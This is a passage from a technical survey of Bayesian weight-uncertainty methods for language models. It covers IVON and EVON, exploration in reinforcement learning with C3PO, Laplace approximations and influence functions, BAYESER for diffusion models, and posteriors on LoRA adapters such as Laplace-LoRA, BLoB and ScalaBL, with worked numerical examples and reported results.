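Adding some correlations does not necessarily remove the error. *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO* (2026) considers a covariance that combines a few correlated directions with independent variances. Optimizing the variational objective within this family still overestimates the predictive variance on the training inputs, unless the true covariance has the same form. Using the objective to set the noise level and the scale of the prior also underestimates the signal-to-noise ratio.

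*SOAP-Bubbles* (Minut, Daheim et al., 2026) rotates the coordinates before treating the weights as independent. SOAP keeps two small matrices for each weight matrix, one for its rows and one for its columns, and runs Adam in the coordinates given by their eigenvectors. The new optimizer, EVON, runs IVON in those coordinates and rotates the resulting variances back, which gives a covariance with correlations between weights. In the two-weight example, the rotated coordinates are the sum and the difference of the weights, which are independent under the true posterior. A diagonal approximation in these coordinates therefore recovers the correct variances, 3.8 for the input $(1,1)$ and 0.2 for $(1,-1)$.

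Minut and colleagues prove that EVON recovers the exact Gaussian covariance for logistic regression, and they report significantly better language-model pretraining than with existing diagonal methods. These results are the strongest answer so far to the objection about correlations. EVON's overhead is similar to SOAP's and higher than Adam's. For a model the shape of Llama 2 7B, the row and column matrices would take about 70 GB and their eigenvectors about another 70 GB, while Adam needs 108 GB in total.

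### Exploration in reinforcement learning

Weight uncertainty can also be used for exploration, which means deliberately trying answers that a model would not normally give. This use doesn't depend on averaging predictions. Blundell and colleagues proposed it in 2015 on a small problem of choosing between actions. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, applied it to language models with about seven billion weights.

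In one kind of training, a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and the model learns to prefer the correct ones. The model learns nothing if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong. The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities but never changes their order, whereas adding noise to the weights can. The best variant of this approach, C3PO, draws four sets of weights from IVON's posterior, generates four answers with each, and compares all 16 with one another.

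Two pretrained models, Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5-Math, were first fine-tuned with IVON and then trained with reinforcement learning for 559 steps. Replacing GRPO, the standard method, with C3PO raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 42.99 to 44.04 for Olmo and from 45.37 to 46.88 for Qwen. The standard errors were between 0.35 and 0.51, so the Qwen gain is fairly clear and the Olmo gain is marginal, although C3PO's gain was reported to be robust across three random seeds. On programming problems, Olmo's score rose from 13.77 to 15.17. The mathematics gains were largest on the hardest problems, where exploration should help most.

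Drawing a single set of weights per step did little for Olmo (42.73) and more for Qwen (46.19), so much of the benefit comes from having several different models answer the same question. C3PO used only 0.8% more arithmetic than GRPO but took about 1.5 times as long, because text-generation software is built to run one set of weights at a time. This slowdown is an engineering problem and will probably shrink.

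The gain depends on the amount of noise. Olmo scored best at $\lambda = 10^9$, where each weight's standard deviation started at 0.001. At $10^{10}$ the noise was about a third as large, and the score fell to 41.42, below GRPO's. At $10^8$ the noise was three times as large as at $10^9$, and training collapsed to a score of zero. The method wins by one point at the best setting but loses at settings ten times higher and lower, so it needs tuning for every new model.

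### Where the variances come from

Under Bayes' rule, a weight's variance would depend on all the data that shaped it. IVON instead computes its variances from the starting constant $h_0$ and the minibatches it processes. If a developer switches from AdamW to IVON after pretraining, the trillions of pretraining tokens have no direct influence on $h$. The squared gradients stored in an AdamW checkpoint can't replace $h$ because they are squares of batch averages, so their size depends on the batch size as well as on the model.

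Venkatkrishna and colleagues show that $h_0$ can have a strong influence. After two passes over about two million fine-tuning examples, fewer than 8% of the values of $h$ differed from $h_0$ by more than 10%, so nearly all weights had about the same variance. It made almost no difference whether reinforcement learning started from these values or from a fresh constant. But replacing IVON's noise with fixed noise of the same size made C3PO perform worse than GRPO. These results are hard to explain together if the benefit comes from a well-estimated posterior. At their setting of $\beta_2 = 0.9999$, the starting constant still has about 95% of its weight after 559 steps.

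The constant also hides the model's uncertainty. With $h_0 = 0.001$ and the weight decay of $10^{-8}$ that they used, a weight that the data don't affect should reach a variance 100,000 times its initial variance. At that $\beta_2$, $h$ would need about 115,000 steps to fall to the size of the weight decay. A short run ends long before then, so the posterior is narrow even in directions that the data don't constrain.

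The effective data size $\lambda$ raises a similar difficulty. Two million fine-tuning texts of up to 4,096 tokens contain at most about eight billion tokens, so the fine-tuning run's $\lambda = 10^{10}$ is roughly right if every token counts as an independent observation. If each text counts as a single observation, $\lambda$ is 5,000 times too large and the standard deviations are about 70 times too small. Tokens in a text are correlated, so the right value lies between these extremes, and in practice people tune $\lambda$ for good results. This sets the posterior's temperature by hand, which changes what the posterior means, as with the cold posteriors discussed earlier.

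These problems are mildest when IVON runs from the first step of pretraining, as in the GPT-2 experiments, because the effect of $h$'s starting value has time to fade and every token can influence $h$. If a model has already been trained with AdamW, a developer who wants variances that reflect the pretraining data has to measure the curvature of the loss at the trained weights on a sample of that data.

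## The case for fitting a posterior to a finished model

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the trained weights, so it requires only the curvature of the loss at those weights and no retraining. For this reason, Daxberger and colleagues recommended it in 2021 for networks that had already been trained.

When Daxberger's team released a software library for Laplace's method, many researchers thought the method was computationally demanding, hard to implement and worse than variational inference or ensembles. The library fits a Laplace posterior in a few lines of code. The user chooses which weights receive a posterior, how to simplify the curvature matrix, how to set the prior, and how to turn the posterior into predictions.

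### Posteriors on the last layer or on a subset of weights

The library's default is last-layer Laplace, which treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the earlier layers fixed. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$, so $f(x) = W\phi(x)$. In a model with the shape of Llama 2 7B, $W$ is the output matrix, which has 131 million of the 6.74 billion weights, or about 2%.

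The outputs are linear in $W$, so the linear expansion of the network in these weights is exact. The Jacobian consists of copies of $\phi(x)$, which the forward pass already computes, so its size is no longer a problem. A classifier with a handful of outputs needs only one large curvature factor, which takes 67 MB for features of length 4,096. Next-token prediction still needs a second large factor, with a row and column for each token in the vocabulary.

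The drawback of a last-layer posterior is that it leaves out uncertainty about the features. Suppose the earlier layers of an image classifier give a photograph of an unknown animal almost the same features as a photograph of a dog. The classifier will then be about as confident in its prediction for the unknown animal as for the dog, although a posterior over the earlier layers might have shown that the resemblance was accidental.

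Subnetwork Laplace, the general version, selects weights anywhere in the network, gives them a Gaussian posterior with a full covariance matrix, and leaves the rest at their trained values. The memory needed for the covariance matrix limits the size of the subset. The matrix takes 6.4 GB for 40,000 weights, which are only 0.0006% of the weights in the Llama shape.

A posterior over the last layer alone may be a better choice than one over all layers, even if K-FAC makes the latter feasible to compute. For image classifiers that were already trained, Daxberger and colleagues usually found that the last layer alone gave better predictions, because the posterior over all layers fitted the data less well. They also found diagonal curvature significantly worse than K-FAC and advised against it.

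### Linearized prediction

A covariance over weights is useful only once it changes the predictions. Linearized prediction does this in four steps.

1. Run the trained model once on the new input $x_*$ to get its output scores $f(x_*; w_*)$.
2. Replace the network with its linear expansion around the trained weights, $f(x_*; w) \approx f(x_*; w_*) + J\,(w - w_*)$, with $J$ the Jacobian.
3. Push the covariance through. Since $w - w_*$ is Gaussian with covariance $P^{-1}$, the scores are Gaussian with mean $f(x_*; w_*)$ and covariance $V = J P^{-1} J^\top$.
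4. Average the probabilities over this Gaussian, either by drawing score vectors and averaging their softmax outputs, which takes no further forward passes, or with a formula.

For a yes-or-no question with a single score $f$ of variance $v$, the usual formula is the probit approximation,

$$p(\text{yes}) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{f}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right).$$

Suppose the last layer has two features, both with a trained weight of 1.5. The first feature was common in the training data and the second was rare, so the posterior precisions of their weights are 1,000 and 1. Inputs with features $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both get a score of 3, which an ordinary network turns into a probability of 0.95. The variances of the two scores are $2^2/1000 = 0.004$ and $2^2/1 = 4$. Averaging over the posterior leaves the first input's probability at 0.95 but lowers the second's to 0.87, because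 the second score depends on a weight that the data barely determined.

The formula divides each score by a number that depends on the input, here 1.0 and 1.6. Temperature scaling, the simplest remedy for overconfidence, divides every score by the same constant. The Laplace posterior can therefore reduce confidence more on unusual inputs, which temperature scaling can't. Neither method changes the answer to a yes-or-no question, because dividing a score by a positive number keeps its sign.

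Linearization also matters for accuracy. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, fitted a small network to noisy samples of a sine curve. With the full curvature matrix, linearized prediction had an NLL of 0.51, while running the real network with weights drawn from the same kind of posterior gave 3.44. With a posterior over only the last layer, where the two methods should agree, the scores were 0.45 and 0.54. Diagonal curvature did badly with both methods (2.58 and 2.50).

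Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, skip the weight posterior. They add the model's own prediction to the training data as if it were an observation, and compute the prediction's probability from the resulting changes in the likelihood, the prior and the curvature. The method avoids sampling, but they tested it only on regression, so it does not yet apply to language models.

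### Results on image classifiers and small Transformers

Daxberger and colleagues tested whether last-layer Laplace makes a classifier less confident about images unlike its training data. A network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 76% confidence on such images. The default Laplace posterior lowered this to 69%, and a variant chosen for robustness lowered it to 56%. An ensemble of separately trained networks averaged 65%.

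Lower confidence on unfamiliar images helps only if it separates them better from familiar ones. The area under the ROC curve, which measures this separation, was 92.1% for the ordinary network, 92.2% for the default Laplace posterior, 92.4% for the robust Laplace variant and 94.0% for the ensemble. Laplace improved calibration but barely helped users spot unfamiliar images. It added almost no training or prediction time, whereas ensembles and variational inference took two to five times as long.

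The Transformer evidence in that study comes from DistilBERT, a small language model, which was tested on detecting toxic comments and rating the sentiment of product reviews. Last-layer Laplace was much better calibrated than the ordinary model, including on comments and reviews from groups of people not in the training data. It was about as good as temperature scaling, which doesn't require curvature.

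### Curvature for models with tens of billions of weights

The clearest proof that K-FAC-style curvature scales to large language models comes from work with a different goal. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know which training texts contributed most to a given response, and used influence functions, a technique from statistics. If $f$ is the log-probability of the response and $\ell(z)$ the loss on a training text $z$, the influence of $z$ is

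$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of the average loss and $\lambda$ is a small constant called damping. The Laplace covariance is $\frac{1}{N}(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ with $\lambda = 1/(N\gamma^2)$, so anyone who can fit this matrix for influence functions can also build a Laplace posterior from it.

The team fitted EK-FAC to the feed-forward matrices of four models, with about 0.8, 6.4, 22 and 52 billion weights, and held the attention matrices, embeddings and normalization layers fixed. To check the estimates, they continued training from the final weights with slightly more emphasis on one text, while penalizing changes in the model's weights and outputs, and measured how much the probability of a given response changed. EK-FAC's estimates correlated with these changes about as well as those of a much slower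 iterative method, and better than estimates that ignored curvature. Most of the checks used small networks, and the only language model checked had 810 million weights.

Even a perfect result on this test would be little evidence of a good posterior. A correlation does not change when every estimate is multiplied by the same number, so the test would not detect a covariance a hundred times too large. The damping, a tenth of each layer's average curvature, is also a strong prior. Where the curvature is a thousandth of the average, the damping makes the standard deviation ten times smaller than the curvature alone would. *Under the Influence* (2026) used plain K-FAC on compressed gradients because the eigenvalue correction did not clearly improve the tracing of training data. But in the earlier one-weight example, the correction changed the estimated curvature from 4 to 3, which changes the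 width of a posterior.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) compared EK-FAC with exact curvature in settings small enough to compute both, and found cosine similarities of at least 0.997. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so this result supports the approximation's directions more than its scale.

Later work reached larger models with products of the Hessian $H$ and a vector $v$, which take only two gradients to compute:

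$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w + \varepsilon v) - \nabla L(w - \varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

*HessFormer* (2025) used Hessian-vector products in the Lanczos algorithm to estimate the Hessian's eigenvalue distribution for a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights. Rounding errors limited the algorithm to ten steps. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) extended this to models with up to 100 billion weights. One Hessian-vector product over a batch of 80 took 22 seconds for a model with 32 billion weights, using eight GPUs.

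A posterior needs eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues, so an eigenvalue distribution is not enough to build one, but the exact products can test the approximations that posteriors rely on. Granziol and Juarev report that curvature matrices that ignore interactions between blocks of weights, as K-FAC does between layers, can have errors as large as the quantity they estimate and give the wrong directions, even in medium-sized language models. They compared against the true Hessian, but Laplace posteriors normally use the Gauss-Newton matrix, so the result may overstate the problem. It is still a serious warning, because K-FAC has to ignore these interactions to keep the computation manageable.

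### A posterior around a released language model

In *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, Jiang and Park (2026) built a posterior around published models with seven to eight billion weights and used it while generating text. Their method, BAYESER, is for masked diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in any order. At each step the model predicts a distribution over tokens for every blank, and a decoding rule decides which blanks to fill. Later predictions depend on the tokens already in place, so a confident early mistake can spoil the whole answer.

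1. Attach rank-8 adapters $BA$ to the query and value matrices of the last few layers, with $B$ at zero, which leaves the released model unchanged.
2. Run training problems for the task through the model with some tokens blanked out, draw tokens from its predictions, backpropagate, and collect K-FAC factors for each adapter matrix.
3. Keep the ten leading directions of each large factor. All other directions keep the variance of the prior.
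4. Draw ten sets of adapter weights from the resulting Gaussian.
5. At each decoding step, average the ten predictions for every blank. Count the blanks whose best token has an averaged probability above a threshold, and fill that many blanks (at least one), starting with those whose averaged distribution has the lowest entropy.

Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method, trains the adapters on a task before fitting a posterior to them. Jiang and Park skip that training, so fine-tuning can't explain any improvement.

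The data determine little of this posterior. Since $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect on the output, so the curvature for $A$ is zero and its posterior is the prior. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, $B$ has 32,768 weights, and the data set the variance in at most $10 \times 8 = 80$ directions among them, out of 65,536 for the whole adapter. These directions have the highest estimated curvature, so poorly chosen noise would do the most damage there. The prior sets the variance in all the others.

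The table gives the results for Dream, a model with about seven billion weights, using the settings that favored calibration. The middle columns show a control that orders the blanks by the entropy of the released model's predictions, without a posterior.

| Task | Standard rule: accuracy | ECE | Entropy order, no posterior: accuracy | ECE | BAYESER: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
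| MBPP (programming) | 57.6% | 0.292 | 57.0% | 0.290 | 56.7% | 0.163 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9% | 0.309 | 57.3% | 0.273 | 55.1% | 0.202 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2% | 0.100 | 78.2% | 0.071 | 76.9% | 0.065 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 42.4% | 0.455 | 40.0% | 0.463 | 43.5% | 0.427 |
| Sudoku | 97.6% | 0.031 | 97.6% | 0.030 | 97.4% | 0.030 |
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 18.9% | 0.665 | 23.9% | 0.601 | 27.8% | 0.257 |

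On MBPP the control did not reduce ECE, so the whole reduction came from the posterior. On GSM8K the control accounted for most of the reduction. The HumanEval result is the most encouraging, because the posterior was fitted to MBPP problems and still worked without refitting.

The gains were much smaller on LLaDA, a model with eight billion weights. On MBPP, BAYESER's ECE was 0.436, against 0.445 for the control and 0.476 for the standard rule. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.4% and ECE rose slightly, and on Countdown, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 28.8%. Jiang and Park did not compare their method with temperature scaling. Averaging over noisy weights tends to lower a model's confidence, and almost any method that lowers confidence would probably help a model with an ECE of 0.3.

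Ordering the blanks by epistemic uncertainty alone gave lower accuracy than ordering them by the full entropy. Epistemic uncertainty was measured as the entropy of the average of the ten predictions minus their average entropy, which leaves only the disagreement between draws. With one uncertain layer and a fairly weak prior, accuracy was 48% on 128 MBPP problems, compared with 57% for the full entropy, and 65% compared with 77% on GSM8K. Ten draws can agree that a blank is still ambiguous, so their disagreement is small and the rule fills the blank too early.

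Decoding takes less computation than ten full passes because the layers before the first uncertain one give the same result for every draw. In a 32-layer model with one uncertain layer, each step takes about 42 layer evaluations instead of 320. On HumanEval, the standard rule took 13.4 minutes, BAYESER with one uncertain layer took 17 to 22 minutes, and BAYESER with four took 29 to 53. Memory rose from 14.4 to about 15.6 gibibytes. None of the runs used an attention cache, so the ratios may differ in software built for fast generation.

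### Noise with a hand-set variance

Yang and Zhang go further and use no data. Their method, B-Trans, draws a random vector for each normalization layer at the start of a response and adds it to that layer's output until the response ends. In a Llama-shaped model with 65 normalization layers of width 4,096, the vectors take about half a megabyte per response. Every entry comes from the same Gaussian, whose standard deviation the user sets by hand (0.02 in one experiment).

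The B-Trans paper calls its result a proxy for a posterior and uses "Bayesian" as a motivation, not as a claim of exact inference. It argues that nobody can sensibly estimate the curvature of a billion-weight model at prediction time without its training data or gradients, and that a wrong estimate might do more harm than uniform noise. But uniform noise loses the main benefit of a Laplace posterior, which is adding less noise in directions where the loss curves sharply. Many current normalization layers have no additive offset, so B-Trans creates new offset parameters fixed at zero and puts the uncertainty there.

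The B-Trans experiments concern variety of answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, B-Trans matched ordinary sampling when each model gave one answer. With up to 16 attempts per question, B-Trans was more likely to produce at least one correct answer. Using it to generate answers during reinforcement learning raised average scores on three mathematics tests from 63.7% to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.0% to 37.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Redrawing the noise at every token instead of once per response cut accuracy on one of these tests from 46.4% to 40.2%. The experiments did not measure calibration, so they support B-Trans as a way to explore but not as a source of uncertainty estimates.

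### Data for the curvature

Most people who download a model do not have its training text. This is less of an obstacle than Yang and Zhang suggest, because any large sample of similar text will give a reasonable estimate of the average curvature.

It is harder to find a substitute for the number of training examples, which multiplies that average. Jiang and Park use the number of token positions in their calibration data. If a model saw two trillion tokens in pretraining and the calibration data contain one million, the data part of the precision is two million times too small, and the standard deviations in well-determined directions are about 1,400 times too large. Their posterior is closer to what someone would believe after seeing only the calibration data, but it is centred on a model that has learned from far more.

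### Models that have not reached a minimum

Grosse and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money and to avoid overfitting. BAYESER has a further mismatch because the released model was never at a minimum of the loss on the calibration problems.

The damped Gauss-Newton matrix $P$, which *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) uses for influence functions, still gives a valid covariance at such weights, but the resulting Gaussian may be centred in the wrong place. If the summed loss has gradient $g$ at the trained weights $w_*$, the quadratic approximation is centred at $w_* - P^{-1}g$ instead of $w_*$.

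In the earlier example of a weight with 100 training examples, a precision of 401 and a standard deviation of 0.05, suppose the average gradient is 0.2 instead of zero. The summed gradient is then 20, so the posterior's centre should move by $20/401 \approx 0.05$, or one standard deviation. With 10,000 examples and the same average gradient, the centre should still move by about 0.05, but the standard deviation is only 0.005, so the centre is off by ten standard deviations. A leftover gradient that is harmless with little data can therefore matter a lot for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

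### Priors for posteriors that narrow with data

More data should narrow a posterior, and the narrowing can be informative. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* fitted last-layer Laplace to a six-layer Transformer that learned modular arithmetic. The epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply when the number of training tasks reached 256, about when the model began to solve unseen tasks.

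For a large pretrained model, the correct posterior may be too narrow to visibly affect predictions. If the average loss per token has curvature 0.001 in some direction, two trillion tokens give the posterior a precision of two billion in that direction, or a standard deviation of about 0.00002. Weight samples that differ by so little will produce nearly identical predictions. The posterior is wide only in directions that the data barely constrain, and its width there comes from the prior.

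In practice, people therefore tune the prior precision until the uncertainty looks useful. Jiang and Park used values from 100 to 2,000, depending on the task. With four uncertain layers, a precision of 2,000 gave 59% accuracy and an ECE of 0.269 on 128 MBPP problems. A precision of 500 kept the accuracy at 59% and reduced the ECE to 0.234. At 200 the ECE fell to 0.050, but accuracy fell to 46%. At 100 the model solved no problems. A user who tuned the prior for ECE alone would therefore have chosen a much worse model.

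The Bayesian alternative is to choose the prior precision that maximizes the evidence, which the Laplace approximation estimates without validation data. For a single weight with trained value 0.80 and a data precision of 400, the evidence is highest at a prior precision of about 1.56, or a prior standard deviation of 0.80. Maximizing the evidence thus sets the width of the prior to the size of the weight. In a network with normalization layers, however, that size depends partly on incidental details of training, so Antorán and colleagues had to correct the procedure.

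Tuning on held-out data avoids this difficulty but makes the result depend on which data the user holds out. Daxberger and colleagues found that the Laplace variant with the best calibration on corrupted and rotated images was slightly worse on ordinary test images.

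## The case for putting the posterior on adapters only

Anyone who fits a posterior around a downloaded model's weights lacks the pretraining data, and so has to guess how many examples the posterior should reflect. Someone who fine-tunes the model with adapters has the new data, so they know how many examples there are, and they train only a small set of new weights. Several research groups therefore keep the billions of pretrained weights fixed and put a posterior only on the LoRA adapters, the pairs of thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.

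*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, which introduced the first method of this kind, Laplace-LoRA, argues that Bayesian methods are more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining. Large pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a small data set tends to make them overconfident. With so few examples, many different adapters fit about equally well, and a posterior can represent that uncertainty. Fine-tuning also takes far less computation than pretraining, so the extra computation for a posterior is easier to accommodate.

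The usual setup puts rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices and on the output layer. For Llama 2 7B, this gives 4.48 million trainable weights. The Laplace-LoRA paper reports roughly 6 million, which would fit if the key matrices also had adapters. A full covariance matrix for 4.48 million weights would still take 80 TB, so every adapter method has to simplify the posterior further.

### Laplace-LoRA

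After ordinary fine-tuning, Laplace-LoRA treats the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$ as two separate linear layers and fits K-FAC curvature to each, with one input factor and one output factor per layer. $A$ maps 4,096 inputs to 8 outputs, so its input factor is 4096 × 4096 and its output factor is 8 × 8. For $B$ the sizes are reversed. Each large factor has as many entries as the frozen weight matrix and 512 times as many as the adapter matrix it describes, so storing them all would cancel LoRA's memory savings.

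The method therefore compresses each large factor during the pass over the data, without ever forming it:

1. Start with a 4096 × 10 matrix $Q$ of zeros.
2. For each new input vector (or output gradient), attach it to $Q$ as an eleventh column.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the result, which finds its strongest directions, and keep the top ten, scaled by their strength, as the new $Q$.
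4. At the end, use $QQ^\top$ in place of the large factor.

As with BAYESER, the data determine the variance along at most 80 directions in each adapter matrix, so the width of the prior matters a lot. Laplace-LoRA chooses this width by maximizing the marginal likelihood of the training data.

The method predicts with the linearized network, which is practical here because a multiple-choice question has only a few answers to score. It averages over samples of these scores. Formulas that avoid sampling, including the probit approximation, did considerably worse, probably because they ignore correlations between the scores of different answers.

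The tests used six datasets. Five are multiple-choice: the small and medium versions of Winogrande (pronoun puzzles), and ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (school science). The sixth, BoolQ, asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The papers on adapter posteriors give ECE in percent, so an ECE of 31.2 means 0.312. On small Winogrande, with 640 training examples, the ordinary adapter had an accuracy of 67.4%, an ECE of 31.2 and an NLL of 3.15. Laplace-LoRA had almost the same accuracy, 67.3%, but an ECE of 2.1 and an NLL of 0.60. Guessing 50% for each answer gives an NLL of 0.69, so the ordinary adapter's probabilities were much worse than guessing and Laplace-LoRA's were better.

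A posterior over the output layer's adapter alone reduced the ECE only to 22.8, and an ensemble of three separately trained adapters reduced it only to 24.7. The all-layer posterior's advantage over the last-layer one shrank when the team tuned the prior on held-out data. The ECEs were then 7.8 and 11.6 respectively, and the NLLs were almost equal.

Fitting the curvature ten times during a 10,000-step run increased the run time by 2% to 14%, so fitting it once would add about 1%. Prediction slows down more, because the derivatives require backpropagation for every question. Lin and colleagues found that it took 4.36 times as long as ordinary prediction.

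### BLoB

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that a posterior fitted afterwards is limited by the weights that training happened to reach. Their method applies Bayes by Backprop during fine-tuning, so the means and standard deviations develop together. It makes only $A$ random:

$$W = W_0 + B\,(M + \Omega \circ E),$$

where $M$ and $\Omega$ hold the means and standard deviations of $A$, and $E$ is standard normal noise.

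$B$ is kept deterministic because LoRA starts training with $B = 0$, so noise in $A$ has no effect at first. If $B$ were also random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and $A$ mapped an input to eight numbers of magnitude 1, each output of the layer would carry noise with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{8} \approx 0.28$ before the adapter had learned anything. The same would happen in every adapted layer.

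Although the entries of $A$ are independent, the resulting weights in $W$ are not. In a rank-1 adapter where $B$ has the entries 2 and −2, an entry of $A$ with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives two weights in $W$ a standard deviation of 0.1 each, and those weights always move in opposite directions. So BLoB captures some correlations between the full model's weights, which an independent Gaussian on each weight could not.

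The prior is Gaussian on $A$ only, and $B$ is trained in the ordinary way. The resulting prior on $W$ allows variation only in the directions that $B$ spans, which change as $B$ is trained on the data. This prior therefore depends partly on the data, although Bayes' rule assumes a prior fixed in advance.

Two changes in BLoB help the variances adapt during a short run. It uses a version of flipout, which gives each example in a batch different noise, and it parameterizes the standard deviation as $\Omega = G^2$ instead of $\log(1 + e^\rho)$. The divergence term contains $-\log \Omega$, whose gradient at $\Omega = 0.0001$ is −200 with respect to $G$ but about −1 with respect to $\rho$, so a tiny initial standard deviation grows much faster under the new parameterization.

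With these changes, BLoB reached 69.1% accuracy on small Winogrande with Llama 2 7B, with a spread of 0.3 points between runs. Plain Bayes by Backprop on $A$ reached 56.5%, with a spread of 7.9 points. Lin and colleagues measured BLoB's training time at 1.11 times that of ordinary LoRA, compared with 4.19 times for plain Bayes by Backprop.

BLoB can predict with the mean weights or average its predictions over draws from the posterior. On the small Winogrande dataset, the mean weights gave an accuracy of 70.9% and an ECE of 20.6. Averaging over ten draws lowered the accuracy to 69.1% and the ECE to 9.4.

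### IVON-LoRA

Cong and colleagues train both adapter matrices with IVON instead of AdamW. The change takes a few lines of code. On a consumer graphics card, a training step took 167 milliseconds, and IVON added 1 millisecond for drawing the weights and 0.5 milliseconds for its update.

Because $A$ and $B$ are both random, the correction $BA$ is a product of Gaussians, which is not Gaussian. Cong and colleagues list this as a limitation. A larger concern is that a fine-tuning run may be too short for IVON's variances to move far from their starting value.

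The variances do carry some information, though. After training, the method sets the 10% of weights with the highest variance in each adapter matrix to zero. Pruning the highest-variance weights preserved accuracy and likelihood better than pruning random ones at every level tested up to 50%. If the variances had stayed near their starting value, the two kinds of pruning would have given similar results.

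Sampling from an adapter posterior can also make generated answers more diverse. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and took a majority vote over 32 answers to each problem. Accuracy was 66.9% with AdamW, 68.3% with IVON's mean weights, and 68.7% with eight answers sampled from each of four draws of the weights. With 512 answers from 64 draws, the gain was 3.7 points.

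### Posteriors with very few dimensions

The posteriors above still have millions of random weights. Before building the benchmark *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, its team tried a far smaller posterior. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, introduced ScalaBL, which inserts a vector $s$ between the two adapter matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A .$$

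Only $s$ is random, and it has as many entries as the adapter's rank. $A$ and $B$ are trained as usual and map the randomness in $s$ to the full weight matrix. At rank 8, each adapted matrix needs eight means and eight standard deviations. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 57 adapted matrices, so this adds 912 parameters, whereas BLoB adds 1.6 million. The posterior for the whole model has 456 dimensions.

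ScalaBL nevertheless performed almost as well as BLoB. On small Winogrande, the ECE was 20.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, 7.9 for BLoB and 8.9 for ScalaBL, and both Bayesian methods had an NLL of 0.51. A posterior with so few dimensions can't represent which individual weights the data determined, so the similar scores suggest that most of BLoB's variances contribute little to these results and a moderate amount of noise in suitable directions is enough.

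Samplawski and colleagues also applied ScalaBL and BLoB to Qwen2.5-32B. Laplace-LoRA ran out of memory on that model even on an 80 GB GPU. The larger model was better calibrated to begin with. On small Winogrande, its ECE was 12.9 after ordinary fine-tuning, 10.9 with ScalaBL and 7.5 with BLoB. On ARC-Easy, all three scored between 1.0 and 1.1, so there was very little calibration error for a posterior to reduce.

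Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*. They write the correction as $ARB$, where $A$ and $B$ are frozen matrices derived from the pretrained weights and only the small square matrix $R$ is trained on the new data. At rank 8, $R$ has 64 entries, so its full covariance matrix has 4,096 entries, compared with 4.3 billion for an ordinary adapter pair with 65,536 weights. A matrix this small makes it practical to model correlations. They fitted the posterior with Laplace or SWAG, and a covariance with two main directions was often sufficient.

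Freezing the outer matrices limits what the model can learn, so it matters how they are chosen. The default takes the strongest directions of the pretrained weight matrix, on the assumption that the new task resembles pretraining. A second version also uses the inputs of the fine-tuning data, to preserve a layer's outputs instead of its weights. A third uses cosine waves, and a fourth uses random directions. The largest model tested was Llama 2 7B.

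### One noise scale for a finished adapter

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, reduce the posterior to a single number. The method takes a finished adapter and finds the largest amount of noise that it can bear:

1. Decompose $B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^\top$ and rewrite the adapter as $B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)$ and $A' = V^\top A$, which leaves the product unchanged.
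2. Give every entry in row $i$ of $A'$ the standard deviation $\sigma_q/d_i$.
3. Measure the NLL on an "anchor" data set, for instance part of the training data, with and without the noise.
4. Find by binary search the largest $\sigma_q$ that changes the NLL by no more than a set tolerance, 0.3% by default, and use it for every layer.

Dividing by $d_i$ makes the noise equally strong in every direction the adapter can reach in the full weight matrix. If $d = (2, 0.5)$ and $\sigma_q = 0.01$, the two rows of $A'$ get standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.02, and multiplying each by its $d_i$ gives 0.01 for both.

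Searching for the widest noise that hardly changes the loss is related to variational inference. Widening the noise reduces its divergence from the prior as long as the noise is narrower than the prior, so the search amounts to minimizing that divergence subject to a limit on the loss. Shi and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to variational inference with a reweighted divergence, provided that the loss curves upward around zero noise. The limit on the loss determines the weight, so it acts as a temperature.

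The method needs no gradients and can also run on unlabelled data, using the adapter's own answers as labels. But the tolerance is a matter of judgement. If an overfitted adapter has a training NLL of 0.02, a 0.3% tolerance allows a change of only 0.00006 and therefore very little noise, even though overfitted models most need their confidence reduced. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend a larger tolerance for overfitted adapters. Because the noise is equal in all directions, the method also doesn't distinguish directions the data determined from those they left open.

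### Bayesian-LoRA

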